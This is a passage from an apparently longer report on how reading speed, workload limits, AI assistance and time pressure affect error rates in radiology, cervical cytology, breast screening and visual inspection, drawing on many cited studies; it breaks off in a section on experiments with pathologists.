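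An earlier paper from the same group complicates the link between speed and error. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors*, matched 564 scans that contained an error with 1,019 error-free scans of the same type by the same radiologists. The scans with errors were read on busier shifts, which averaged 50 scans against 45 for the error-free scans. But the radiologists had spent longer on the scans they got wrong, 16.3 minutes against 14.8.

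The extra minutes probably did not cause the errors. A difficult scan takes longer to read and is easier to get wrong. The researchers also measured time from the end of the previous report, so a phone call during a reading would count as reading time. Such calls are common. On-call radiologists at one hospital took an average of 72 in a 12-hour night shift. If a high volume of scans does harm through tiredness and interruptions, cutting staff could lead to more errors even if each scan still gets the usual amount of time.

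Some evidence also links tiredness to diagnostic error. Among almost 3 million scans that one company read remotely for hospitals, errors were most frequent about nine hours into a shift. In smaller tests, radiologists were worse at detecting fractures and lung nodules after a day's work than before it. Among 32 newly qualified specialists, most made more errors at night than by day, although 10 made fewer.

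The remote-reading company's shifts with errors averaged 13 scans an hour, and its shifts without errors averaged 11. This is weak evidence that speed causes errors, because radiologists have more chances to make a mistake on a busy shift, even if speed has no effect on any single scan. Ivanovic and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2024 paper by counting errors per scan.

### Fast readers and hurried readers

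Other evidence suggests that speed matters little. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a study by Stefan Lazic, a radiologist at St George's Hospital in London. Lazic compared each of 57 scans on which the reader had failed to mention an abnormality with a scan of the same kind that the same person had reported correctly at a similar time of day. Readers spent an average of 25.8 minutes on the CT scans with a miss and 25.0 minutes on the others. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes.

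Lazic concluded that speed appears to matter less than other human and technical factors. But with only 27 CT scans and widely varying times, the true difference in reading time could be anywhere from about 8 minutes less on the missed scans to 10 minutes more. Matching the scans also doesn't ensure that they were equally hard, so a radiologist who gave a difficult scan the usual 25 minutes may still have rushed it.

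Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* summarises a literature review by the radiologists Lawrence Muroff and Leonard Berlin, who found both accurate and inaccurate radiologists among fast and slow readers. They concluded that speed does not influence accuracy, but this goes further than their evidence, most of which they considered anecdotal or too small to generalise from.

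Comparing fast and slow radiologists can mislead about how speed affects error, because they may also differ in experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to check brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Without AI, the three most experienced took an average of 154 seconds per scan and found 94% of the aneurysms. The three least experienced took 228 seconds and found 69%.

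The difference between fast and slow radiologists mostly reflects skill, so those figures don't show that making the same radiologist read faster, as a quota does, would be safer. Telling the beginners to finish in 154 seconds would take away a third of their time without giving them the experts' years of practice, and they would probably find fewer aneurysms.

Comparing scans read by the same radiologist, as Lazic and the 2023 neuroradiology study did, removes differences in skill but leaves differences between the scans. To remove both, researchers have to set the reading speeds themselves and assign scans to them at random. The 2015 experiment did this, so its result deserves more weight than its size alone would suggest, but it needs to be repeated with many more radiologists and smaller changes in pace.

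### Setting a limit without knowing the safe number

An American lawsuit shows what can happen when there is no agreed time for a reading. According to the ACR Bulletin (2020), the magazine of the American College of Radiology, a 64-year-old man on blood thinners hit his head on a filing cabinet. The radiologist reported a bruise on the scalp but allegedly missed bleeding around the brain, and the man later died. Computer records showed that the radiologist had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on 691 images, or about half a second each. The patient's lawyer used these records to negotiate a larger settlement, which came to $2 million.

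Half a second per image is less reckless than it sounds, because radiologists scroll through a CT scan much as one watches a film, looking for something that suddenly stands out. According to a 2022 review in *Radiology*, a typical workload in private practice leaves slightly less than a second per image. If care were judged by seconds per image, the same scan would need five times as much attention when cut into slices a fifth as thick.

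The review concluded that the evidence did not yet support any limit on radiologists' workload, speed or hours. According to the review, accuracy almost certainly falls at some point, but an arbitrary cap could leave scans unread and slow down people who work well at a fast pace. Its example was the American cap on trainee doctors' hours, which reduced fatigue but has not consistently made patients safer.

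Some professional bodies have set limits on reading speed. The British college of radiologists recommended in 2012 that its members read up to six CT or MRI scans an hour, or up to two if the scans are complex. The Japanese college set a limit of four an hour in 2022. Over a nine-hour shift, the British limit allows 54 scans and the Japanese limit 36, while Ivanovic and colleagues recommend 19 to 26. The American College of Radiology has set no limit, although US law caps the number of slides that laboratory staff may screen for cervical cancer in a day.

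These numbers differ, which supports the review's point that nobody knows the right one. But a hospital without a formal limit still has an implied time budget, which no one has shown to be safe either. *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals* found that staff who handled more CT scans a week spent less time on each person screened for lung cancer. The paper suggests that busier sites may work more efficiently, but the staff may equally have been hurrying.

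### Time saved by marks and drafts

AI can shorten a reading without rushing the radiologist, because it does part of the work. The largest study of draft reports in everyday care, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), found a useful but modest saving. When radiologists in a group of 12 hospitals could start from an AI draft, their average time to report an X-ray fell from 189 seconds to 160 (15.5%).

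Colleagues compared 400 reports that had started from a draft with 400 that had not, without knowing which were which, and found no difference in accuracy. The radiologists typically made the equivalent of 31 changes per 100 words on chest X-rays and 63 on others, so they were not simply signing the drafts. But 400 reports are too few to detect a change in rare mistakes. If the share with a serious miss had doubled from 1% to 2%, the expected number would have risen from four to eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

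Other studies report larger savings. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which introduces an AI model for CT scans, radiologists estimated that it halved their time per scan, from 26 minutes to 13. The paper leaves diagnostic accuracy for a separate evaluation. A hospital that staffed for a halving but saved only 15.5% would have about 60% of the reading time it needed. For prostate scans, *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* lists changes in reading time that range from a drop of more than half (170 seconds to 66) to an increase (about 4 minutes to 4.7).

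A reporting template can save more time than the AI added to it. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tracked the eyes of eight trainee radiologists and medical students as they reported 35 chest X-rays in three ways. Writing in their own words took 88 seconds per image, filling in a template with drop-down lists took 37, and correcting a template that AI had already filled in took 25. The template alone therefore accounted for 51 of the 63 seconds saved.

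The readers were also more accurate with the AI's help. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with a panel of experts, they scored 0.58 when writing in their own words, 0.60 when filling in the empty template and 0.71 when correcting the AI's answers. The AI alone scored 0.81, so on average the readers' corrections made its reports worse. More time might have helped them find the AI's mistakes, or it might have led them to change more answers that were already right. Experts would probably have done better than these readers, and the AI had an advantage because it was trained on images from the same hospital.

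AI drafts can contain more critical errors than radiologists' reports. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) found an average of 0.06 critical errors per AI draft and 0.03 per report by a radiologist. A reviewer would have to correct half the critical errors in the drafts to match the radiologists' usual standard. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, drafts raised the quality score of junior radiologists' reports from 4.12 to 4.36, but a senior radiologist still reviewed every report before the hospital used it.

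It also matters which readings get shorter. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI reduced the average reading time from 14.8 seconds to 13.3. The time fell only for images that the AI considered normal, from 13.1 seconds to 10.8, and stayed at about 18.5 seconds for images with findings. This is a sensible way to divide attention if the AI rarely misses anything. But when it does miss something, the radiologist will probably spend less time on that image than they would have without the AI.

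### When the AI is wrong

Wrong advice can lead even experienced radiologists to misread images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% among the inexperienced and 46% among the very experienced.

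The researchers made up the suggestions, keeping the first ten correct to build trust and making 12 of the next 40 wrong. A real screening tool with that error rate would not stay in use for long, so the experiment shows that radiologists can be misled but not how often this happens in clinics.

Kim and colleagues tested readers with the real mistakes of a commercial AI program, which put at least one false mark on a healthy artery in half of their 20 brain scans. Without AI, inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 63% of their readings of those spots. With the false marks, that share fell to 23%, and they recommended more follow-up scans. Very experienced readers were certain in 63% of their readings with or without the marks.

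All three groups read faster with AI, by between 19% and 28%. The beginners found every aneurysm with AI and 69% without it, although they may also have raised more false alarms. The experts saved 36 seconds per scan with no measurable loss of accuracy. The software seems to have shortened a proper review for the experts, while the beginners became more willing to believe a false mark.

Fear of blame can make people defer to software, just as trust can. Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. This deference leads to extra scans, while in the Polish job centres it led staff to leave doubtful profiles unchanged. In both cases, the person has more to fear from contradicting the software than from agreeing with it.

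Two other results are more encouraging. For *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) gave three readers of chest CT scans draft reports, half of which contained planted errors. Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds to 435 with a draft, and the finished reports contained slightly fewer serious errors than those written without one. The study covered only 59 reports, and four of its authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from AI than from a colleague.

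Whether AI advice helps or harms readers overall depends on how often the AI is right. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points. An AI that is usually right would therefore help these readers overall, even though it would cause some mistakes they would not have made alone. None of these experiments combined AI advice with time pressure, though some laboratory studies of deference have.

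In everyday practice it is harder to tell trust from deference. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at an American hospital group that introduced AI between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right or started checking its marks less carefully. According to the paper, the data fit both explanations.

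The number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 a month to 10.4, while patients' death rates hardly changed. This is only somewhat reassuring, because ten scans a month are a small part of a radiologist's job, and the authors accept that changes in staffing could explain the rise. The "diagnostic speed" they describe as stable is the time from the doctor's order to the diagnosis. It averages more than three and a half hours and includes the wait for the scan, so it can't show how long anyone spent reading.

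Death rates are also an insensitive measure of missed clots. About 10% of the scans showed a clot, and the paper puts mortality at over 30% without treatment and under 10% with it. If radiologists had missed an extra 5% of clots, about one more patient in 1,000 would have died. Since about 50 in 1,000 died within 30 days anyway, a study of this size could easily have failed to detect the change.

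### Removing the second reading from breast screening

The best evidence that AI can replace some of a reviewer's work comes from breast screening. In many programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram separately, and cases that either finds suspicious go to a meeting for a decision. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether most mammograms need a second reader.

Software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist read images with a low or intermediate score and two read those with a high score. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. At that rate, 100 examinations need 110 readings instead of the 200 required for double reading, which is consistent with the 44.2% reduction in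 screen-reading workload that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports.

The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. Its main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

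| | AI with one or two readers | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new system if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. Their best estimate was a 12% fall, with a plausible range from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The system therefore narrowly passed, but the trial did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

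Finding more cancers does not always benefit patients. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding some of them early may have helped, but others might never have caused harm.

Even so, this evidence is a much better basis for changing staffing than a forecast of minutes saved. The researchers tested fewer readings on patients, kept a comparison group and waited to see which cancers had been missed. That took nearly five years from the first patient to the final results. By contrast, the Australian government included Robodebt's savings in its budget before the pilot began.

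MASAI provides little evidence about reading speed. It removed whole readings but did not test shorter times for those that remained. It also changed the number of readers and gave them AI marks at the same time, so it can't show the effect of either change alone. A screening service that copied the trial and also asked each radiologist to read more mammograms an hour would be making a change the trial did not test.

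*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that recorded reading times. It covered more than 460,000 women at 12 sites where two radiologists still read each examination. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use AI. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

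The AI tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on those and 30 seconds on untagged ones. When they cleared an image that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again, and these examinations took 99 seconds. The researchers could not record reading times without AI, so part of the difference may be because normal images are easier to read.

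Radiologists may have missed some cancers in the quick readings. Among mammograms that the AI tagged as normal, they found 13 cancers per 100,000 with the AI and 23 without it. They may have looked less closely because of the tag. But these rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and the radiologists may have used the AI for easier cases. Even if haste explained the whole gap, that would mean about 16 missed cancers, while radiologists found 204 after accepting one of the AI's alerts. They accepted slightly fewer than half of the alerts they saw, so they were not following the AI blindly.

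Results elsewhere were similar, though the savings were smaller. In Denmark, AI reduced readers' workload by 33.5%, and detection also rose. In the UK, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* estimated that a similar system could save up to 31% while finding 10.4% more cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing the second reader with Google's software and calculated that reading time would fall by 32%. But when the researchers connected the software to 12 working clinics, the new images differed from the old ones, and the researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging images as suspicious.

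Some of the time saved on readings can also go into extra discussions. When another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, replaced one of the two radiologists with AI, individual readings halved but the number of cases that needed a joint discussion rose by 38%. In an announcement of the final MASAI results, quoted in AJMC's *Change is Coming*, lead author Jessie Gommers said that radiologists could use the saved time for other clinical tasks, which might shorten patients' waits. If reading mammograms takes up half of a radiologist's week, 44% fewer readings frees 22% of the week. In that case, a hospital that cut 44% of its radiologists because of the trial would remove twice as much working time as the AI had saved.

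## Speed and missed defects in visual inspection work

Factory inspectors, baggage screeners, radiologists, laboratory staff who read cervical smears and people who check the output of good software all look for something that usually isn't there. If 1% of items are faulty, an inspector who passes everything without looking is right 99% of the time, so most shortcuts do no harm. The others let faults through, and researchers can measure how many by hiding a known number of faults and counting how many people find.

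### How the chance of finding a fault grows

The standard model of visual search assumes that an inspector's eyes land on parts of an item at random and sometimes return to places they have already seen. If finding a defect this way takes five seconds on average, the chance of finding it within t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/5), which has the same form as the earlier curve for a reviewer's minutes. Of 100 defects, the inspector finds 63 in the first five seconds, 23 in the next five and 9 in the five after that.

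An inspector who works across the item in order, never looking at the same place twice, finds defects at a steady rate and has found them all after ten seconds. A small cut in time does more harm to this kind of search than to a random one. Cutting this inspector's time from ten seconds to eight misses 20 more defects in 100, while cutting the random searcher's time from fifteen seconds to twelve misses about four more. Real inspectors probably fall between the two.

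The industrial engineer Colin Drury described seven studies of working speed in *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy*. The results were similar across products, and search models partly explained them. Drury proposed using the measured trade-off between speed and accuracy to choose the most economical speed, and then using that speed to decide how many inspectors to employ. An agency that budgets for a saving first reverses this order, because it fixes the number of inspectors before it knows the resulting error rate.

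*The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* explains that factories can improve speed and quality together, despite the trade-off between them, by changing the whole system, for example with better equipment.

Later, *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992) worked out the best inspection speed by balancing the cost of time against the cost of errors. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* then did the same for systematic search. A simplified example with invented prices shows how much the best speed depends on how common faults are. Suppose an inspector's time costs 1p a second, a missed defect costs £100, and the search follows the random curve above. Another second is worth paying for until the chance that the item still has an undetected defect falls to 1 in 2,000.

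| Share of items with a defect | Best time per item | Share of defects missed | Defects missed per 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 seconds | 0.5% | 5 |
| 1% | 15 seconds | 5% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 3.5 seconds | 50% | 5 |

If a factory makes its products a hundred times more reliable, the ideal inspector speeds up so much that customers receive as many defective items as before, and the only benefit is the inspection time the factory saves.

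### When faults are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task, Wolfe and colleagues cut prevalence, the share of bags containing a target, from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% (figures from *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Researchers have since found the effect in searches for other targets, including letters, road hazards and skin lesions.

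Drury divided inspection into finding a suspicious spot and deciding whether it is a fault. *Evaluating the two-component inspection model in a simplified luggage search task* (2009) applied this model to 24 novices. The rarity of targets seems to affect both parts. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and declare it clear sooner. They also become less willing to report a target, which reduces both correct detections and false alarms.

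Some of the effect may be habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep giving the same answer can start to give it too quickly. A reviewer who has clicked "approve" 200 times in a row may do the same.

Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which both radiologists and US airport screeners were susceptible. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners, but without a matching rate for common threats, that figure can't show that rarity caused the misses. The items may have been unusually well hidden.

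Slowing people down may not help much either. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and making them respond more slowly. Detection of rare targets increased only when the researchers inserted bursts of images in which targets were common and told people how they had done. This method, which resembles the planted test images that some employers use, also produced more false alarms. Searchers who have to wait before answering don't necessarily spend the wait searching, so a minimum time per case could fail for the same reason.

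### What happens when the software improves

As a tool becomes more accurate, its errors become rarer, and the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of them. If people checking software behaved like the searchers in the baggage task, a reviewer checking 1,000 outputs would miss 35 of the 500 errors made by a poor tool (7%) and 3 of the 10 made by a good one (30%).

The public is much better off with the good tool, even though the reviewer's miss rate has more than quadrupled. This is more encouraging than the factory model, in which the number of missed defects stayed the same. But the reviewer now checks about 143 outputs for each error caught, instead of about two, which makes cutting the reviewer's job look like an easy way to save money. Anyone who estimates the reviewer's value from a trial in which errors were common will also overestimate it, because they will expect 9.3 of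 the 10 errors to be caught.

That estimate goes beyond the evidence, because looking for a weapon in an X-ray image is different from checking an income against a payslip. Cervical screening is closer to the reviewer's job, because for more than twenty years software has selected what the human looks at.

### The 100-slide limit

A Pap test looks for early signs of cervical cancer. A laboratory spreads cells from the cervix on a glass slide, and a cytotechnologist searches them under a microscope and passes suspicious slides to a pathologist. A slide can hold 5,000 to 100,000 cells, and only a few may be abnormal.

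In November 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* described "Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), the pathologist Ann Moriarty recalls that some laboratories at the time paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) the following year. The CLIA rules limit each person to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, which allows 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine 50.

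The number came from expert consensus, according to *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official. Moriarty says more bluntly that the number had no scientific backing, but still considers workload limits one of the main reasons screening quality has improved since 1988.

The legal limit of 100 slides was meant to be a ceiling, and laboratories must also set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist, based on performance, and reassess it every six months. But Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had a personal limit equal to the legal maximum. Moriarty warned that laboratories could come to treat the maximum as a quota. Bredt had also never seen a laboratory catch its own breach of the limit. Managers checked that nobody had exceeded 100 slides but forgot to adjust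 for the hours worked.

### Counting slides that a machine has searched

In 2003, the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and picks 22 small areas, or fields of view, for the cytotechnologist to examine. If all 22 look normal, the cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative. If any look abnormal, they must search the whole slide by hand. The FDA set the limit at 200 slides a day. A rival system, FocalPoint, followed in 2008 with 10 fields per slide and a limit of 170 slides a day.

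Faison (2012) of the FDA explained where these numbers came from in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*. During trials at four laboratories, researchers recorded how many slides each cytotechnologist screened per hour. They excluded days with less than four hours of screening and data from anyone whose accuracy fell. They then multiplied a rate near the top of the range (the 85th to 90th percentile) by eight hours, with no allowance for breaks. The result was a theoretical maximum for fast, accurate people, and Faison stressed that it was never a target for everyday work.

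The limit also depended on how many slides needed a full manual search, which was 22% in the ThinPrep trial. From this, the FDA estimated that checking the fields alone took 1.35 minutes per slide, and checking the fields and then the whole slide took 6.15 minutes. At those rates, 200 slides would take 12.5 hours in a laboratory where half needed a full search.

Government inspectors found that laboratories were counting machine-assisted slides in different ways, so the FDA issued a rule in 2010. A slide counts as half if the cytotechnologist views only the fields the machine selects, as one if they search the whole slide by hand, and as one and a half if they do both. The total may not exceed 100. The table applies the old and new limits to the ThinPrep system.

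| Slides needing a full search | Old limit | What fits in 8 hours on the FDA's estimates | Limit under the 2010 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 356 | 200 |
| 22% | 200 | 200 | 139 |
| 50% | 200 | 128 | 100 |

The new rule adjusts for difficult slides and leaves some slack, which few throughput targets do. But a full search uses three times as much of the daily allowance as a quick negative, so a cytotechnologist under pressure to finish more slides has a reason not to start a full search, just as a reviewer has a reason not to override. According to Bredt, some people in the field had a different objection. They thought one and a half was too much for a full search, because someone who has viewed the fields already has an impression of the slide.

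### Detection as daily volume rose

In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested higher volumes with the ThinPrep system. Three cytotechnologists, who differed in experience and usual speed, gradually raised their output over three phases. They had no minimum number to reach. A second team, led by Levi, repeated the design with FocalPoint and three other cytotechnologists.

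Above 100 slides a day, the cytotechnologists spent less time on each field, chose to search fewer slides in full and missed more abnormalities. Elsheikh wrote in a 2015 article that most of the missed abnormalities were visible in at least one of the fields the machine had selected, so the cytotechnologists had looked at the abnormal cells without recognising them. Similarly, software that puts the right payslip at the top of the file may not help a reviewer who has no time to read it.

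Six people is a small sample, but the studies compared each person with themselves at different speeds, which separates the effect of pace from differences between workers. Because the pace rose with each phase, practice should have made the later, faster phases more accurate, although accumulated tiredness could have made them less accurate.

According to Elsheikh (2012), these studies and the FDA's trials counted every slide as one. If 22% of slides need a full search, 100 slides count as only 72 under the 2010 rule, so accuracy began to fall at a pace well below the legal limit.

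In November 2011, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended a maximum of 70 slides a day for machine-assisted screening, no more than seven hours of screening a day, and a full search of at least 15% of slides. Gagnon (2012), in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*, told a federal advisory committee that four other professional bodies had endorsed the recommendations. An article in CAP Today argued that because "Cytotechnologists are not machines," limits should allow for breaks and time spent on the computer.

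### AI screening and the limits since 2012

The recommended limit of 70 did not replace the federal limit of 100. In 2016 Gutierrez presented a government study that had timed 102 cytotechnologists. The median time to search a slide by hand was close to the 4.8 minutes that the law implies, which suggests that the experts of 1988 had guessed a typical pace fairly well. We can't tell from this whether that pace is safe. Gutierrez noted that basing the limit on the 75th percentile, to allow for slower reviews, could require changing it.

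Gutierrez proposed giving each cytotechnologist personal slide weights, which the imaging system would update from their speed over the previous two to four weeks. This would suit people who are naturally fast or slow. But the number of slides allowed could ratchet up for someone who began to skim, because they would record shorter times. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a fixed range, which would limit this effect.

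The newest machines use AI. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes a program that scans a slide and displays 30 images of cells, with another 30 available. The cytologist must look through the whole gallery. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* lists staff shortages and short turnaround targets among laboratories' strong reasons to want such a tool. Each AI-assisted case counts as half a slide, so one person may review 200 a day, at 2.4 minutes each.

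Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) reports the manufacturer's trial of 1,994 slides at four laboratories. With AI, cytologists and pathologists identified 81.5% of slides with high-grade abnormalities or cancer, compared with 74.0% by hand. They also wrongly put 5.2% of the other slides in that category, up from 2.8%. Results varied by site, and at one laboratory the share of abnormal slides of any grade that readers detected fell from 93.2% to 87.7%. The AI reading always came last, at least two weeks after the previous one, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

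Hologic also compared the speed and accuracy of the 12 cytologists. Their median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, and the faster ones found about as many abnormal slides as the slower ones. But each person chose their own pace, so the results provide little evidence about how accurate cytologists are when hurried. They also weren't working full-time on the study, so Hologic didn't test how accurate they were on the 200th case of the day.

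The AI trial also doesn't show how often cytologists miss abnormal slides when such slides are rare. About 36% of its slides were abnormal, compared with 7.3% in the original ThinPrep trial. If the low-prevalence effect holds for cytologists, they will miss a larger share of abnormal slides in ordinary work than they did in the trial.

New York may loosen its daily limit on cervical slides, which is stricter than the federal one. The current maximum is 80 slides per person, and a laboratory director can raise it to 96 only for someone with enough experience and a good record of accuracy. Draft revisions in the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) would apparently raise the maximum to 100 for everyone and remove the separate approval. Laboratories would still have to base personal limits on performance and re-examine 10% of the slides that cytotechnologists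 report as negative.

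## Time pressure and deference to machine recommendations

In a real office, it is hard to tell whether time pressure makes reviewers more deferential, because rushed reviewers and reviewers who trust the software both click "accept". In experiments, researchers set the time limit and know which recommendations are wrong, so they can better separate haste from trust.

### Agreeing more and judging worse

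Time pressure could make a reviewer agree with the software more often, whether it is right or wrong. It could also make the reviewer worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose software decides 1,000 applications and gets 900 right. The table uses invented figures to compare an unhurried reviewer with two hurried ones.

| Reviewer | Agrees when software is right | Agrees when software is wrong | Overrides | Software errors that stand | Correct outputs overturned | Total errors |
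|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 95% | 40% | 105 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Hurried, agrees more | 99% | 65% | 44 | 65 | 9 | 74 |
| Hurried, judges worse | 92% | 67% | 105 | 67 | 72 | 139 |

The reviewer who agrees more lets through 25 extra software errors but makes fewer mistakes overall, because they rarely overturn a correct output. An agency that looked only at total accuracy would conclude that haste had helped. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* similarly argues that average performance can hide blind spots. The reviewer who judges worse overrides as many outputs as the unhurried one, so the override log would show no change.

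To separate the two effects, researchers need cases with known answers, so that they can measure how often people agree with right outputs (R) and wrong ones (W). People are deferring more if both rates rise together, and judging less well if the gap between the rates narrows. Psychologists often measure the gap as d′ = z(R) − z(W), where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Here d′ is about 1.9 for both the unhurried reviewer and the one who agrees more, and 1.0 for the one who judges worse. Many researchers report only how often people followed wrong advice, which rises in both cases.

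### Experiments with a clock

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

The effect of greater deference on accuracy depends on how often the machine is right. In a yes-or-no task, suppose the machine is right with probability p, and agreement with both right and wrong advice rises by x percentage points. Accuracy then changes by (2p − 1)x points. A 10-point rise in agreement raises accuracy by 8 points if the machine is right 90% of the time, but lowers accuracy by 2 points if the machine is right 40% of the time.

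In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested whether people catch more of an AI's errors when they have more time. After some practice, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass a course, with the AI's prediction in view. The researchers had switched 8 of the 36 AI predictions from right to wrong. Participants disagreed with 48% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds per student, and with 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with only about 10% of the other predictions at every time limit, so the extra time seems to have improved their judgement rather than just making them disagree more often. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a plausible range from under 2 to 27 percentage points.

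In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave 316 people logic puzzles about which medicine to prescribe to imaginary aliens. A program recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and a wrong or second-best one otherwise. Some participants saw timers, including one that suggested a minute per puzzle. When the recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, people with timers followed 59% of the bad recommendations, compared with 41% for people without timers.

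Timers only slightly lowered the average score of people who saw the recommendation at once, from 0.77 to 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average for people with no AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Seeing the recommendations therefore seems to have prevented most of the harm from hurrying, even though hurried people followed more of the bad ones. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people worked both with and without timers. Their agreement with bad recommendations rose only from 51% to 56% with timers, which could be chance.

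*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) came closer to separating deference from poor judgement. About 300 people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine, then saw an AI's opinion and could change their answer. Under time pressure, they earned a bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. In the group that also saw explanations written by ChatGPT, time pressure made people less likely to accept a valid correction from the AI and less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. Deference alone would have made them accept more valid corrections, so their judgement must have got worse.

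The results were less clear across all the groups. People under pressure, whether from deadlines or from fines for wrong answers, gave up right answers more often, but pressure had no clear effect on how often they accepted valid corrections. People with the deadline took 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 for those without one, even though they could usually have earned the bonus at the normal pace. A target may therefore speed people up more than it requires.

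### Pathologists and programmers

The newer experiments include professionals. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

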